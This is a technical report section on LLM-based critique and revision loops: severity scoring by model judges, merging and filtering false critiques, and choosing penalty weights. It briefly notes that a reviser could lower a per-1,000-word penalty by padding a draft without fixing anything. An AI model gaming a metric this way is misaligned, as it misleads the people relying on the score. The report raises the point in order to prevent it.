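Their judge reads the original and the faulty text and answers with a single digit from 0 to 4. A 0 is a surface change such as a capital letter. A 4 is an error that reads perfectly well, so that nothing alerts the reader. The program takes the probabilities of the five digits, rescales them to add up to 1, and computes

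expected severity = 0 × p0 + 0.25 × p1 + 0.5 × p2 + 0.75 × p3 + 1 × p4

where p0 is the probability of a 0, and so on. Three invented issues show what the average adds and what it can hide.

| Issue | p0 | p1 | p2 | p3 | p4 | Most likely level | Expected severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear pronoun | 0 | .05 | .50 | .30 | .15 | 2 | .64 |
| Odd choice of word | .15 | .30 | .50 | .05 | 0 | 2 | .36 |
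| Changed number | .50 | .02 | 0 | .02 | .46 | 0 | .48 |

The pronoun and the odd word have the same most likely level, but the pronoun's expected severity is well above the odd word's. The changed number's most likely level is 0, so a program that used only that level would ignore it. Using expected severity avoids this but still ranks the changed number below the pronoun, even though the judge gives the changed number a 46% chance of being the worst kind of error. Averaging a panel's scores has the same weakness. A builder who wants to catch serious errors could therefore also keep the probability of the top levels and send any issue with a high one for a second check.

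The expected severity correlated better with readers' ratings than the most likely level did in Vietnamese (.66 against .63) and Chinese (.82 against .77), but worse in English (.81 against .85). Its clearer benefit is breaking ties. Among errors of broadly similar severity, using the most likely level left 70% to 81% of pairs tied.

The formula assumes that the steps between severity levels are equal. It also requires the judge's probabilities, which some providers do not offer. Asking the same question several times and averaging the answers approximates the same number but takes more calls. If the judge returned no usable digit, Nguyen and Zang asked once more and, if that failed too, assigned the highest severity so that a failed reading could not make an error look harmless.

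Their scale measures whether a reader could recover the original, which is only part of what this report means by severity. In the prompt, changing a birth year from 1999 to 1989 is a 4 because nobody could detect it, though in most texts it would do no harm. A judge of medicine leaflets has to consider both whether a patient would notice the error and what would happen if they didn't.

### How labelling goes wrong

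Judges often overstate how serious an error is. Wang had an expert review 340 answers that model judges had marked 2.0, a moderate error. The expert would have given 33.5% of them 0 or 0.5. The judges had penalised correct answers for including many caveats, using a synonym such as "emperor" for "king", omitting a minor qualification or rounding a number. In a pilot of 100 answers, judges caught every answer that an expert scored 2.5 or higher, but only 18% of the answers they flagged at that level deserved it. A reviser working from those flags would find about one real problem in every five or six.

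People also mark minor errors as serious. In Al Sharou and Specia's study, some translators marked grammar and style errors as critical, although the guidelines told them not to. Several found it hard to ignore lesser errors, and some doubted that anyone should accept a translation with any errors. A builder can detect this habit in an automatic judge by checking how many of its serious labels a human reviewer agrees with. The total number of serious labels is a weaker signal, because a bad draft may have many serious errors.

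A severity scale can also fail by defining its levels by error type. *ERRORQUAKE* reserves its top two levels for fabrication, so a made-up book title can score 4.0, while a doubled dose that comes from misreading the leaflet might score no higher than 3.0. Wang reports that 39% of high-severity errors were fabrications, compared with none of the low-severity ones, and concludes that severe errors differ from mild ones in kind rather than degree. But that result is partly due to how the scale defines its levels. A builder can check for this problem by counting how often each type of error receives each level. If every factual error is critical and every style error is minor, the judge is probably basing severity on the type.

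Judges can also apply the same scale differently. Wang found significant differences in leniency between judges and dealt with them by rotating the judges across answers. Rotation evens out these differences when comparing models over thousands of answers, but it doesn't help a single draft that gets a lenient judge. The simplest way to test for these differences is to give every judge the same list of issues and compare their severity labels.

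Comparing the judges' ordinary output is less informative, because they may report different errors. In Kocmi and colleagues' trial of Error Span Annotation, one group marked 0.45 errors per passage and another marked 1.00, but they labelled similar shares as major (37% and 32%). Comparing only those shares would have missed the difference in how many errors each group marked.

### What a calibration set should contain

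Before relying on a judge, a builder tests it on a calibration set, which is a collection of issues with agreed severity labels. The set should include errors of the same type but different severity, such as a wrong founding year and a wrong dose, and errors of different types but the same severity, such as a missing decimal point and a dropped "not". A judge that assigns severity by error type will then mislabel some of them.

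The set also needs correct text that looks wrong, such as temperatures converted from Celsius to Fahrenheit, rounded figures, synonyms and heavily qualified answers, since judges are known to penalise some of these. It should also include omissions, with the source text beside the draft, because Al Sharou and Specia traced some of their translators' disagreements to people who had read only a fluent translation, not the original.

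A random sample of drafts may contain hardly any serious errors of a given kind. In that study, the translators into Chinese and Arabic recorded no errors in numbers across the 100 sentences. Nguyen and Zang avoided this problem by sampling equally from errors their judge had rated low, medium and high. A builder can also plant errors. Kocmi and colleagues replaced part of some translations with random words to check whether annotators were paying attention. The annotators marked the planted error in 56% of cases with Error Span Annotation and 76% with MQM. A plausible error, such as a wrong dose, is a harder and more realistic test than random words.

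Several people should label the set independently and write down what they think each error would cause a reader to do. Their average is more reliable than one person's view, and if they still disagree after discussion, recording a range is better than forcing a single answer. Training them first appears to help. For Italian, agreement (kappa) was .91 between a translator who had attended a training session and one who had asked for clarification, but .65 to .70 between either of them and a translator who had only the written guidelines. The pattern was similar for Arabic but not for Chinese. Nguyen and Zang admitted readers to their study only if they answered four of five practice questions on severity correctly.

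Some of the labelled issues can go into the judge's prompt as examples, but the builder should test the judge on others. Examples may not help much, since Almaghout and colleagues found that adding them did not improve agreement with people. The builder should also repeat the test whenever the judge changes. Nguyen and Zang's provider replaced the model version they were using during their work, and they warn that severities are comparable only within one version.

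## Merging critiques and removing false ones

Once a panel has labelled its issues, the simplest next step is to join the lists and hand them to the reviser. Patel, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) did this for computer code in *AIME*. They had GPT-4o evaluate each program separately for syntax, logic, correctness, readability, running time and redundancy, then joined the six critiques end to end. This raised the error detection rate by up to 62% and the success rate on test cases by up to 16%, compared with a single evaluation that covered everything.

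Joining the lists of critiques helps a loop find faults, but it doesn't sort them. Each of the six evaluations had the same length limit, so comments on readability could take up as much of the combined list as comments on correctness. No separate step removed duplicate or mistaken reports.

The five reports on Draft A show what such a step would do. Suppose a draft gets 25 penalty points for each critical error, 5 for each major one and 1 for each minor one, which is a common scale in translation evaluation.

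| List of issues | Points | Total |
|---|---|---|
| All five reports | Dose 25, storage 5, sentence 4 twice at 1, repeated word 1 | 33 |
| After merging the two reports on sentence 4 | Dose 25, storage 5, sentence 4 1, repeated word 1 | 32 |
| After removing the false report on storage | Dose 25, sentence 4 1, repeated word 1 | 27 |

Merging lowers the total by only one point here because the duplicate was minor. If the style judge and the general judge had also reported the dose as critical, the raw total would have been 83, and merging would have reduced it to the same 32. A wrong dose is equally dangerous whether one judge or three report it. The number of judges who report an issue is evidence that the issue is real, so a program should store that number with the issue but leave it out of the penalty.

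### Splitting and matching

A program can only merge or remove issues that it can tell apart. If the general judge writes "sentence 4 is hard to follow and there is no storage temperature", and only one of these complaints is true, the program needs to handle them separately. As a single issue, they would get one severity label and one verdict, so the program would have to keep the false complaint or lose the true one.

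Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback*, avoid this by having each judge write its critique in units that each cover one flaw. Each unit gives the flaw's location, a description, a suggested revision, the criterion it falls under and its severity. In its report on Draft A, the fact judge might give the location as "sentence 2", the description as "says twice a day, but the leaflet says once a day", the suggestion as "change to once a day", the criterion as "accuracy" and the severity as "critical".

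Splitting can also go too far. "The dose is wrong" and "a patient could take too much" are a fault and its consequence, and a program that listed them separately would deduct 50 points for one error. A workable rule is to count one issue for each correction needed.

The same rule helps with matching. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review*, describe EquiReview-R, a system that checks and revises automatic reviews of scientific papers. When they measure how many known issues a review covers, they count two concerns as the same only if they share both the alleged failure and the condition that would resolve it. For example, a missing proof of a lemma and a missing analysis of how fast a method converges are separate concerns, even if both relate to the same theorem.

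Location alone is a poor guide to whether two critiques describe the same error. If the wrong dose had been in sentence 4, a program that matched critiques by sentence could have merged the critique about the dose with "sentence 4 is too long", and the reviser might have shortened the sentence without correcting the dose. Similar wording can also mislead, because one judge could write "the dose is wrong" about the number of tablets and another could write it about how often the patient takes them.

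Merging two different issues by mistake usually does more damage than failing to merge duplicates, which inflates the penalty and repeats an instruction. A mistaken merge can remove a true issue from the list, and tests by Lee and colleagues suggest that the reviser will then leave that fault uncorrected. EquiReview-R therefore records whether two concerns are identical, overlapping or distinct, or whether one is a narrower part of the other. Replacing these relations with a same-or-different decision made its results worse. In a leaflet loop, a program could merge identical issues and link overlapping ones, showing the linked issues to the reviser together while keeping a separate severity for each.

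### When judges disagree about severity

Merging critiques can leave one issue with several severity labels. The program can take the highest label, take the median, or ask for a recheck. Three hypothetical errors, each reported by three judges, show where the highest-label and median rules fail.

| Error | Labels | Correct label | Highest | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Twice a day" for "once a day" | Critical, minor, minor | Critical | Critical | Minor |
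| A repeated word | Major, minor, minor | Minor | Major | Minor |
| "Take with food" left out | Minor, minor, minor | Major | Minor | Minor |

Taking the highest label protects against judges that underrate a serious error, but it also means that a minor error counts as serious if any one judge overrates it, which becomes more likely as the panel grows. Suppose each judge has a 10% chance of labelling a given minor error as serious, independently of the others. The highest of three labels is then wrong 27% of the time and the highest of nine 61% of the time, while the median of three is wrong only 3% of the time.

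The median fails when most judges miss the reason an error is serious. If each judge has only a 30% chance of recognising that a wrong dose is critical, the median of three labels is critical 22% of the time, while the highest label is critical 66% of the time. With an even number of labels, the median can also fall between severity levels. The median of a critical label (25 points) and a minor one (1 point) is 13 points, which doesn't correspond to any level.

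A recheck sends the disputed issue to another judge, along with the relevant passages from the draft and the leaflet and a description of the reader. The new judge should not see the earlier labels. Lan and colleagues kept their judges from discussing the texts because, in a preliminary study, models' critiques were easily influenced by other critiques. A recheck takes an extra call, and it fails if the new judge underrates the error for the same reason the earlier ones did. No recheck happens when all the judges agree on the wrong label, as with the missing "take with food".

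For a medicine leaflet, it seems sensible to recheck any issue that some judges label minor and others label major or critical, and to keep the most severe label until the recheck is done. A loop that edits blog posts could use the median label and skip the recheck to save model calls, since a wrong label would matter little.

### The cost of a false critique

False critiques do more harm when issues are weighted by severity, because a false issue rated critical goes to the top of the list and can outweigh everything else in the draft. In an unweighted list, it would be one item among many and would mostly waste the reviser's effort.

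Draft B, the accurate summary, has five minor faults and a penalty of 5, against 27 for Draft A. Suppose a judge misreads the leaflet and reports Draft B's correct dose as a critical error. If nobody checks the report, Draft B's penalty rises to 30, and a loop that keeps the draft with the lower penalty will choose Draft A, which tells patients to take double the dose. If the loop revises Draft B instead, the reviser may "correct" the dose and introduce a serious error. Such false alarms are not rare, since most of the high-severity flags in Wang's pilot were undeserved.

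More cautious judges make fewer false claims, but they also miss more real faults. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes this trade-off in CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to find bugs in code. The researchers paid programmers to insert subtle bugs and then rate critiques of the altered code. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, but also more likely to contain nitpicks and bugs that did not exist.

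They give an example of two critiques of the same program. One correctly describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim, while the other contains only two quibbles, both accurate. Counting false claims favours the critique with the quibbles, although the one that found the bug is arguably more useful. That critique would also suit a severity-weighted loop, provided that something removes the false claim before the reviser acts on it.

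McAleese and colleagues made the trade-off adjustable. Their program generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + length modifier × number of highlighted passages

The reward model is a separate model trained to predict how people would rate a critique. A larger length modifier favours critiques that comment on more passages, which catch more bugs but contain more false claims. The researchers could therefore choose a balance between the two without retraining the critic, though they did not know which was best.

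Programmers who edited CriticGPT's comments did better than any setting of the modifier. They often deleted comments and less often added any, and the resulting critiques caught about as many bugs as the model's own, with fewer nitpicks and invented bugs. So a loop can let its judges report freely and remove the false issues afterwards. In 2024 people had to do the removal, and later systems try to automate it.

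### Revising the list before adding to it

EquiReview-R is one attempt to automate that step. It works on a list of concerns, and it checks whether a concern is valid before judging how much it matters. A concern is major only if resolving it could do at least one of the following:

- change the validity, scope or evidence of one of the paper's principal claims
- materially alter the interpretation of a central result
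- affect the credibility of the main evaluation

Moderate concerns call for some local analysis or qualification, and minor ones mostly affect presentation. These definitions depend on a fault's consequences, whatever its type, as a good definition of a critical error in a leaflet does.

Zhang and colleagues measure two failures separately. A major omission occurs when a review misses a valid major concern or stops while one is still unresolved. A major overcritique occurs when a review keeps a major concern that it should have removed or substantially narrowed. A builder would reduce omissions by searching for more issues and overcritique by checking the ones already found, so a single error rate that combines the two wouldn't show which to do.

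A study of earlier reviews showed why checking should come first. In reviews from a system designed to find as many issues as possible, 96.3% of the concerns had never been confirmed, narrowed or rejected. An earlier refinement method changed none of the initial concerns in 320 papers, because it only revisited concerns that already had a provisional verdict.

EquiReview-R first writes an evidence record for each unresolved concern. The record contains the alleged failure, its location, the strongest evidence for and against it, and the condition that would settle the matter. The system then assigns one of seven outcomes.

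| Outcome | What happens to the concern | Leaflet example |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | Stays in the review | The dose is wrong |
| Narrowed | Stays, with a smaller claim | "All the dosing advice is wrong" becomes "the daily frequency is wrong" |
| Refuted | Leaves the review | The storage temperature is missing |
| Merged | Leaves as a separate concern | The second report on sentence 4 |
| Resolved | Leaves the review | A term seemed undefined, but the next sentence explains it |
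| Unresolved, high consequence | Stays visible, even if the review has a length limit | A warning may be wrong, but the scan of the leaflet is illegible there |
| Unresolved, lower consequence | May be hidden by a length limit | The tone may be too formal for patients |

The system looks for missing concerns only after this revision, using two searches. One is given the paper without the current list, so that the list can't steer it away from a problem. The other is also given the revised list and checks aspects of the paper that the list doesn't cover. The system merges any new concerns into the list, then decides whether to stop, run another round or defer to a person because it lacks evidence or expertise.

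The main test compared EquiReview-R with E3, the system that produces the initial list, on 271 AI papers that EquiReview-R had not seen before. Because EquiReview-R makes about three times as many model calls as E3, Zhang and colleagues also ran a version of E3 with nearly the same number of calls and the same amount of generated text. That version used the extra computation to generate more criticism.

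| System | Calls per paper | Papers with a major omission | Papers with major overcritique | Concerns shown per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E3 | 8.0 | 14.4% | 15.5% | 17.6 |
| E3 with matched computation | 23.7 | 13.7% | 17.3% | 21.9 |
| EquiReview-R | 23.5 | 12.5% | 8.1% | 12.9 |

Overcritique fell from about 42 papers to 22, a drop of 7.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 11.6), and omission did not get measurably worse. The most informative comparison for a builder is the matched version of E3, where spending three times as much on further criticism left overcritique slightly higher. The benefit came from using the calls to check existing concerns.

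Two further tests make it less likely that EquiReview-R simply produces fewer critiques. When Zhang and colleagues inserted known faults into papers, EquiReview-R found 95.8% of them and raised false concerns about 3.3% of the clean versions, compared with 96.7% and 10.8% for the matched E3. Removing the revision step from EquiReview-R increased overcritique from 8.1% to 14.2%, and removing either search increased omission to about 17%.

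The stopping rule was less decisive. The system stopped on 142 of the 271 papers and missed a major concern in eight of those. For the other 129, it returned a revised review and the questions it could not settle. A leaflet loop built this way would need someone to answer such questions for a large share of its drafts.

All the reference labels came from models. GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra judged each concern separately, and GPT-5.6 Sol decided when they disagreed, which happened on 30.3% of items. The three belong to one family and may share errors. Agreement between the first two was 0.74 on whether a concern was valid but only 0.52 on how much it mattered, so the judgment closest to severity is the least reliable part of the measurement. However, in three quarters of the cases where overcritique disappeared, both judges agreed on importance. Nobody revised the papers, so the experiment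 can't show whether the shorter list would lead to better ones.

### Sorting flawed critiques

A single model can review all the critiques together, rather than gathering evidence for each issue in turn, and separate the sound issues from the flawed ones. Lan and colleagues do this in MultiCritique, which they built to produce training data. Four models independently criticise the same response, and GPT-4 then puts each unit of their critiques into one of seven quality categories. People defined the categories and gave each a score from 1 to 5 for how badly a unit of that kind is flawed. This score rates the critique rather than the response, so a critique that wrongly calls a long sentence fatal could be rated badly flawed even though the sentence does little harm. Finally, GPT-4 merges the accurate units and rewrites or drops the rest.

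To see whether this helped, Lan and colleagues trained the same small model on critiques from different sources.

| Source of the training critiques | Quality of the trained model's critiques, out of 10 | Successful revisions in mathematics and code |
|---|---|---|
| Merged and filtered | 5.17 | 20.9% |
| GPT-4 alone | 5.07 | 18.4% |
| Claude 1 Instant alone | 5.01 | 19.0% |
| Qwen 1.5 72B alone | 4.89 | 17.7% |
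| InternLM2 20B alone | 4.84 | 17.5% |

The merged critiques did slightly better on both measures. GPT-4 was also one of the four critics, sorted the units and scored the trained model's critiques, so the scores could favour critiques that GPT-4 rates as convincing. The share of successful revisions is stronger evidence because it depends on correct answers and working code. However, the experiment tests a model trained on the merged critiques, so it provides only indirect evidence about a loop that uses such critiques directly.

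A model asked only whether a critique is correct may approve most of the false ones. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) found that 14 model judges often recognised over 96% of valid outputs but typically caught under 25% of invalid ones. Asking for evidence against each issue, as EquiReview-R does, at least requires the model to look for a reason to reject it. For the storage report, the model would search Draft A for a temperature and quote the sentence that contains it. An ordinary program can then confirm that the quoted sentence is in the draft.

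### Correcting the text as a test

Acting on a true critique should also improve the text. *MQM-APE* (Lu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) uses this to filter reported translation errors. A model lists the errors in a translation with their severities. It then corrects one error at a time, always starting from the original translation, and compares each corrected version with the original. If the correction doesn't improve the translation, the program discards the error. The model makes each comparison twice to reduce the effect of any preference for one position.

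In Draft A, the dose issue would stay because changing "twice a day" to "once a day" would improve the summary. The storage issue would go, since the draft already gives the storage temperature.

Lu and colleagues tested the filter with eight models. The table covers four of them, with figures before and after filtering.

| Model | Pairs of translation systems ranked as people ranked them | Flagged words that people also marked | Words flagged as serious that people also marked as serious |
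|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 77.4% to 83.2% | 9.0% to 10.4% | 4.9% to 5.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 82.5% to 85.0% | 16.2% to 17.2% | 11.1% to 11.7% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 87.2% to 88.3% | 9.9% to 10.3% | 6.7% to 6.9% |
| Tower 13B | 83.6% to 85.0% | 21.2% to 21.4% | 16.1% to 15.8% |

The filter improved most of the results. Dropping errors at random instead made them worse, so the gains did not come just from shorter lists. Most of the discarded errors were minor. But the filter improved the lists themselves only a little. The last two columns show that human annotators had not marked about four fifths or more of the words still flagged after filtering. Some of those flags may be real errors that the annotators missed, since people also disagree a good deal about errors. The models were also open ones from 2024, much weaker than current models.

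The comparison step was lenient. Six of the eight models recognised at least 90% of the corrections that an automatic translation metric rated as improvements. But when the models labelled a correction an improvement, the metric also rated it as one only 57% to 80% of the time. Leniency lets some false issues through, but this is safer than discarding a true and serious one.

This test checks whether the new text is better, so in a leaflet loop a false complaint could pass if its "correction" reads more smoothly. A judge that scores mainly on style might also find no improvement when a single word changes from "twice" to "once". The judge would need to see the leaflet beside both versions and answer a question about what the patient would do. The filter also more than triples the text the model generates, from about 47 tokens (pieces of words) per passage to about 156.

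Tower 13B did slightly worse on serious errors after filtering, possibly because it sometimes fixed several errors at once, which made it hard to tell which correction had helped. Lu and colleagues suggest filtering only minor errors. That would suit a severity-weighted loop, which could check serious issues against the source and use trial corrections to filter the minor ones.

Lan and colleagues use revisions in a similar way to compare whole critiques. Four small models each write eight revisions from a critique, and a reward model scores all 32. A pair of critiques stays in the training data only if the one that GPT-4 rated higher also leads to better revisions on average. The trained model's critiques scored 6.07 out of 10 with this filter, but only 4.84 when pairs were selected by GPT-4's ratings alone, which was below the 5.71 the model had scored before that stage of training.

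### Keeping only what a majority supports

Filtering by agreement takes less work, because it needs neither evidence nor a second opinion on each issue. *CriticGEC* (Chang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to Chinese grammar correction. A critic model reads the same sentence four times and writes a critique each time. A reviser makes a separate revision from each critique, and a program splits the revisions into single edits. The program keeps an edit only if at least three of the four revisions contain it, with the same operation, position and content.

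Comparing edits avoids having to decide whether two differently worded critiques mean the same thing. With an untuned Qwen3-8B as the reviser, it also raised precision (the share of edits that were right) from 47.6% with one critique to 54.8% with four. Recall (the share of needed edits that the system made) fell from 42.2% to 40.0%. In a test with six critiques, requiring more of them to support an edit generally raised precision further and lowered recall.

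That trade-off makes sense for grammar, where needlessly changing a learner's sentence does real harm and missing a particle error rarely hurts anyone. Chang and colleagues chose a measure that weights precision more heavily than recall. For a wrong dose, recall matters more than precision, and the majority rule could drop the error in several ways.

When merging drops a serious error, the most likely reason is that too few critiques mention it. If each of four critiques independently has a 30% chance of finding a dose error, at least three will find it only 8% of the time.

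Different corrections can also split the vote. Suppose two revisions replace "twice" with "once", and the other two replace "twice a day" with "once daily". All four correct the dose, but no edit gets three votes, so the program restores the original error.

Specialised judges make the rule even less suitable. Chang and colleagues drew their four critiques from one model with one task, so an edit that appeared only once was often a random slip. In the leaflet panel, only the fact judge compares doses with the source, so it will often be the only judge to report a dose error, even when it is right. A builder could therefore require a majority for minor issues and check any serious issue against the leaflet, even if only one judge reported it. Serious errors would then not need support from judges that don't check for them, and each false report would require one extra check.

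### Keeping a record of dropped issues

Any filter will sometimes discard a true issue, so the program should keep what it drops. EquiReview-R keeps a permanent history of every concern, including the evidence for and against it and each change to its status. Refuted, merged and resolved concerns are removed from the review but stay in the history. For the storage report on Draft A, the entry might read: "General judge, major, storage temperature missing. Refuted: the temperature is in sentence 6."

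If a patient or an editor later finds an error, the history shows whether every judge missed it or a filter removed it, which are problems that need different fixes. A builder can also use the history to count how many of each judge's serious issues turn out to be false. For that count, the record must keep the original severity label even when a recheck changes it.

The record is also useful in later rounds. A judge that reads the revised draft afresh may again complain that the storage temperature is missing, and the program can reject the complaint without another check if sentence 6 hasn't changed. If the reviser has cut that sentence, the old verdict no longer applies and the complaint may now be true.

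A revision loop that keeps no record of earlier rounds can also repeat the same changes. Chang and colleagues describe a sentence about core technologies and national security that lacked a phrase. Their critic correctly flagged the gap, but its later critiques kept calling for a switch between two acceptable ways to fill it, equivalent to "a foundation for" and "a safeguard for". They note that tracking earlier revisions could prevent this.

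## Choosing severity weights and adding up penalties

After merging and checking, Draft A has three real issues. The wrong dose is a critical error, which adds 25 points, and the long sentence and the repeated word are minor errors, which add 1 point each, for a total penalty of 27. Changing the weights changes the totals and can change which draft wins.

### The penalty formula

Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues (2024), in *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement*, give the formula that MQM uses:

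penalty = sum over all errors of (type weight × severity weight)

The type weight depends on the kind of fault and the severity weight on the harm it does. Where texts differ in length, the program also divides by the number of words, and it usually multiplies by 1,000 to get a readable figure:

penalty per 1,000 words = 1,000 × penalty / number of words

If Draft A has 300 words, its 27 points become 90 per 1,000 words. A reviser could lower that figure to 60 without correcting anything, by padding the draft to 450 words. Evaluators usually count the words of the source text instead, which prevents this because the reviser can't change the leaflet's length. A loop that only compares drafts of one leaflet doesn't need to divide by word count.

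Dividing by length also makes a critical error count for less in a long document. In one example from Lommel and colleagues, the client accepts up to 10 points per 1,000 words, and one critical error adds 25 points. That error fails a 1,000-word text, but a 5,000-word text passes because the error adds only 5 points per 1,000 words. Readers seem to judge long texts more strictly than this. A large buyer of translations asked its evaluators to note where the score felt wrong, and found that the formula was too harsh on short samples and too lenient on long ones. One major mistranslation was enough to fail a single page, but the buyer wanted a seven-page sample to fail at three or four such errors rather than seven. Lommel and colleagues therefore propose a curve that allows fewer errors per page as the text gets longer.

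The type weight is normally 1 for every type. A client can raise it for accuracy in a legal text or for style in an advertisement. Leaving the type weights at 1 seems safer in a loop that already labels severity, because a weight of 3 for accuracy would triple the penalty for even a harmless factual error.

### Published weights

*Preliminary Stage*, part of an MQM tutorial, gives the default severity weights as 0, 1, 5 and 25. WMT (2025), the annual conference on machine translation, uses a narrower scale to score translation systems. The European Parliament's Directorate-General for Translation (2024), in *Evaluation of translation assignments*, uses a wider one to mark its contractors' work. All three allow comments that carry no penalty or a tiny one.

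| Scheme | Minor | Major | Critical | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MQM default | 1 | 5 | 25 | A starting point that each project adapts |
| WMT | 1, or 0.1 for punctuation | 5 | 5 | Comparing translation systems |
| European Parliament | 50 | 150 | 1,500 | Marking contractors' translations |

Lommel and colleagues recommend weights that grow exponentially with severity, because the risk to the reader does too. They don't derive the weight of 25 from any measurement of harm. According to the tutorial, no single set of weights suits every project.

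Only the ratios between weights matter when comparing drafts, so the Parliament's much larger numbers can be divided by 50 to give 1, 3 and 30. On this scale, a major error carries a smaller penalty than under MQM and a critical error a slightly larger one. The large numbers suit the Parliament's formula, which subtracts 100 × penalty / number of characters from a top mark of 100. Any sample shorter than 1,500 characters counts as 1,500. With a type weight of 1, a critical error takes 100 marks off such a sample, reducing its mark to 0, but only 10 marks off a sample of 15,000 characters.

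WMT's weights come from *Experts, Errors, and Context*, which kept the minor weight at 1 and tried major weights from 1 to 10. For each combination of weights, the researchers drew 10,000 alternative test sets by resampling the translated passages, and counted how often the ranking of systems matched the ranking from the full set. A major weight of 5, with 0.1 for minor punctuation, gave the best combined stability across two language pairs, matching the full ranking 39% of the time for English to German and 28% for Chinese to English. These weights also ranked the systems in the same order as professional translators' overall ratings.

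So the weight of 5 keeps the ranking of systems steady. It doesn't measure how much more a major error hurts a reader. The 0.1 weight was also chosen for a practical reason. Some systems always used the wrong style of German quotation mark, which a simple program can fix, and the researchers wanted such errors to affect the ranking only when systems were otherwise equal. A punctuation error that changes the meaning still gets a penalty of 5.

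A builder should be careful about copying WMT's fixed score of −25 for an untranslated passage. A translated passage with six major errors gets −30, so a reviser rewarded with these scores would sometimes do better by not translating at all.

### When error counts replaced overall ratings

The same study of human evaluation shows how much a ranking can change when evaluators mark errors instead of giving a general impression. It covered ten sets of translations in each language pair, some by machines and some by people. The conference's original ratings came from crowd workers for Chinese to English, and from researchers and translators for English to German. Those ratings put one of the human translations into German last of ten. They covered only one human translation into English, and put it last of nine.

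When professional translators marked errors and a program added up the penalties, every human translation ranked above every machine translation. The new ranking correlated weakly with the old one for German and negatively for English. About twice as many pairs of systems had statistically significant differences as in the old ranking.

Much of this change came from the evaluators rather than the severity weights. A separate group of professional translators, who rated the same texts from 0 to 6 without marking errors, also put every human translation first, while crowd workers using the same scale did not. Pairs of translators did agree more when they marked errors (0.58 for German and 0.41 for English) than when they gave overall ratings (0.30 and 0.17). Part of that gap may come from how the researchers grouped the penalties, since totals of 1 and 5 fell in the same band. Marking errors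 also cost three times as much as overall ratings.

Counting only the major errors gave almost the same ranking as the full score. Among the machine translations into German, the average penalty from minor errors ranged only from 1.14 to 1.32 points per passage, while the penalty from major errors ranged from 0.94 to 1.73. When texts have about the same number of minor errors, the exact weight of a minor error has little effect on which text scores best.

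### Weights as an exchange rate

A set of weights determines how many minor faults count as much as one serious error. Suppose the judge labels the dose error major. With MQM's weights, Draft A scores 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 and Draft B, with its five minor faults, scores 5, so the loop keeps Draft B. But if Draft B had eight minor faults, it would score 8, and the loop would keep Draft A, which doubles the patient's dose. If the judge labels the dose error critical, Draft A scores 27, and the loop would keep it only if Draft B had at least 28 minor faults.

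| Weights | Label on the dose error | Draft A | Draft B | Minor faults at which Draft B loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MQM default | Major | 7 | 5 | 8 |
| MQM default | Critical | 27 | 5 | 28 |
| WMT | Critical | 7 | 5 | 8 |
| European Parliament | Major | 250 | 250 | 6 |
| European Parliament | Critical | 1,600 | 250 | 33 |

The severity label matters far more here than the choice between MQM's weight of 25 for a critical error and the Parliament's equivalent of 30. With the Parliament's weights and a label of "major", the two drafts tie. Under WMT's scheme, even a correct label doesn't help protect the patient, because critical errors get the same weight as major ones. That is reasonable for ranking systems over thousands of news passages, but not for judging a medicine leaflet.

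Builders can set the relative weights of errors by asking the people responsible for the text. Lommel and colleagues suggest asking how many minor errors would be acceptable in 1,000 words, and how many major ones. If the answers are ten and two, a major error should carry five times the penalty of a minor one. If asked the same question about wrong doses, people will probably say "none". No finite weight can guarantee that, because enough minor errors will always add up to a larger penalty, so builders need a separate rule that no number of minor errors can outweigh a wrong dose. The pass mark also needs scrutiny, because it can let a critical error through. Lommel and colleagues mention a client who might accept 28 penalty points per 1,000 words in technical help written by users. A 1,000-word text whose only error is critical would score 25 and pass.

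Judges that overstate severity distort the trade-off between serious and minor errors in the other direction. In *RUBRIC-MQM*, Kim (2025) gave GPT-4o translations with the errors already highlighted and asked only for labels. The test set had equal numbers of major and minor errors, but the model labelled 64% major and 19% minor, and gave no answer for most of the rest. If a judge like this called three of Draft B's five style faults major, Draft B's total would rise from 5 to 17. Draft B would then lose to Draft A if the judge labelled Draft A's dose error major, but would still win if the judge labelled it critical. A wide gap between the critical and major weights therefore gives some protection against inflated labels on less serious errors.

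Kim replaced the fixed weights with a score out of 100 for each highlighted error, guided by a written description of each score range. Sentence scores then correlated at up to .35 with people's overall ratings, compared with .10 for the original prompt and .16 for human error labels with fixed weights. This is weak evidence against fixed weights, because the figures come from a single set of professional translations with few errors, and .35 is the best result from several combinations of model and method.

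That best result came from averaging the scores of the errors in a sentence, but a revision loop should add them up instead, because a sum can't fall when a draft gains a fault. For example, a draft whose only fault is the wrong dose has an average penalty of 25. If the reviser adds a repeated word, the average falls to 13, although the draft is now worse.

### Which issue to fix first

A reviser with a list of issues also needs to know where to start, and some of those issues may be false. Suppose an issue has probability p of being real and a severity weight of w. If it is real, correcting it removes w penalty points. If it is false, there is nothing to remove. The expected saving is therefore

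priority = p × w + (1 − p) × 0 = p × w

A critical issue, such as a dose error, that is 50% likely to be real has a priority of 0.5 × 25 = 12.5. A minor issue that is 95% likely to be real has a priority of 0.95 × 1 = 0.95. The dose error ranks first, and would do so with any critical weight above 1.9.

This formula leaves out the damage from "correcting" something that was right. If the harm of a needless change is h points, the expected gain from acting at once is

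p × w − (1 − p) × h

Changing a correct dose creates a critical error, so h is also 25. At a probability of 50%, the gain is 12.5 − 12.5 = 0. The program should therefore check the dose issue against the leaflet first, and the reviser shouldn't change the dose until the check is done. For a long sentence, h is close to zero, so the reviser can change it without a check.

A builder can estimate the probability that a critical report is real by measuring what share of that judge's critical reports are real in the calibration set. A judge's stated confidence, such as "90% sure", may be unreliable. At the 18% found in Wang's pilot, a critical report would start with a priority of 0.18 × 25 = 4.5, the same as a major issue that is 90% certain.

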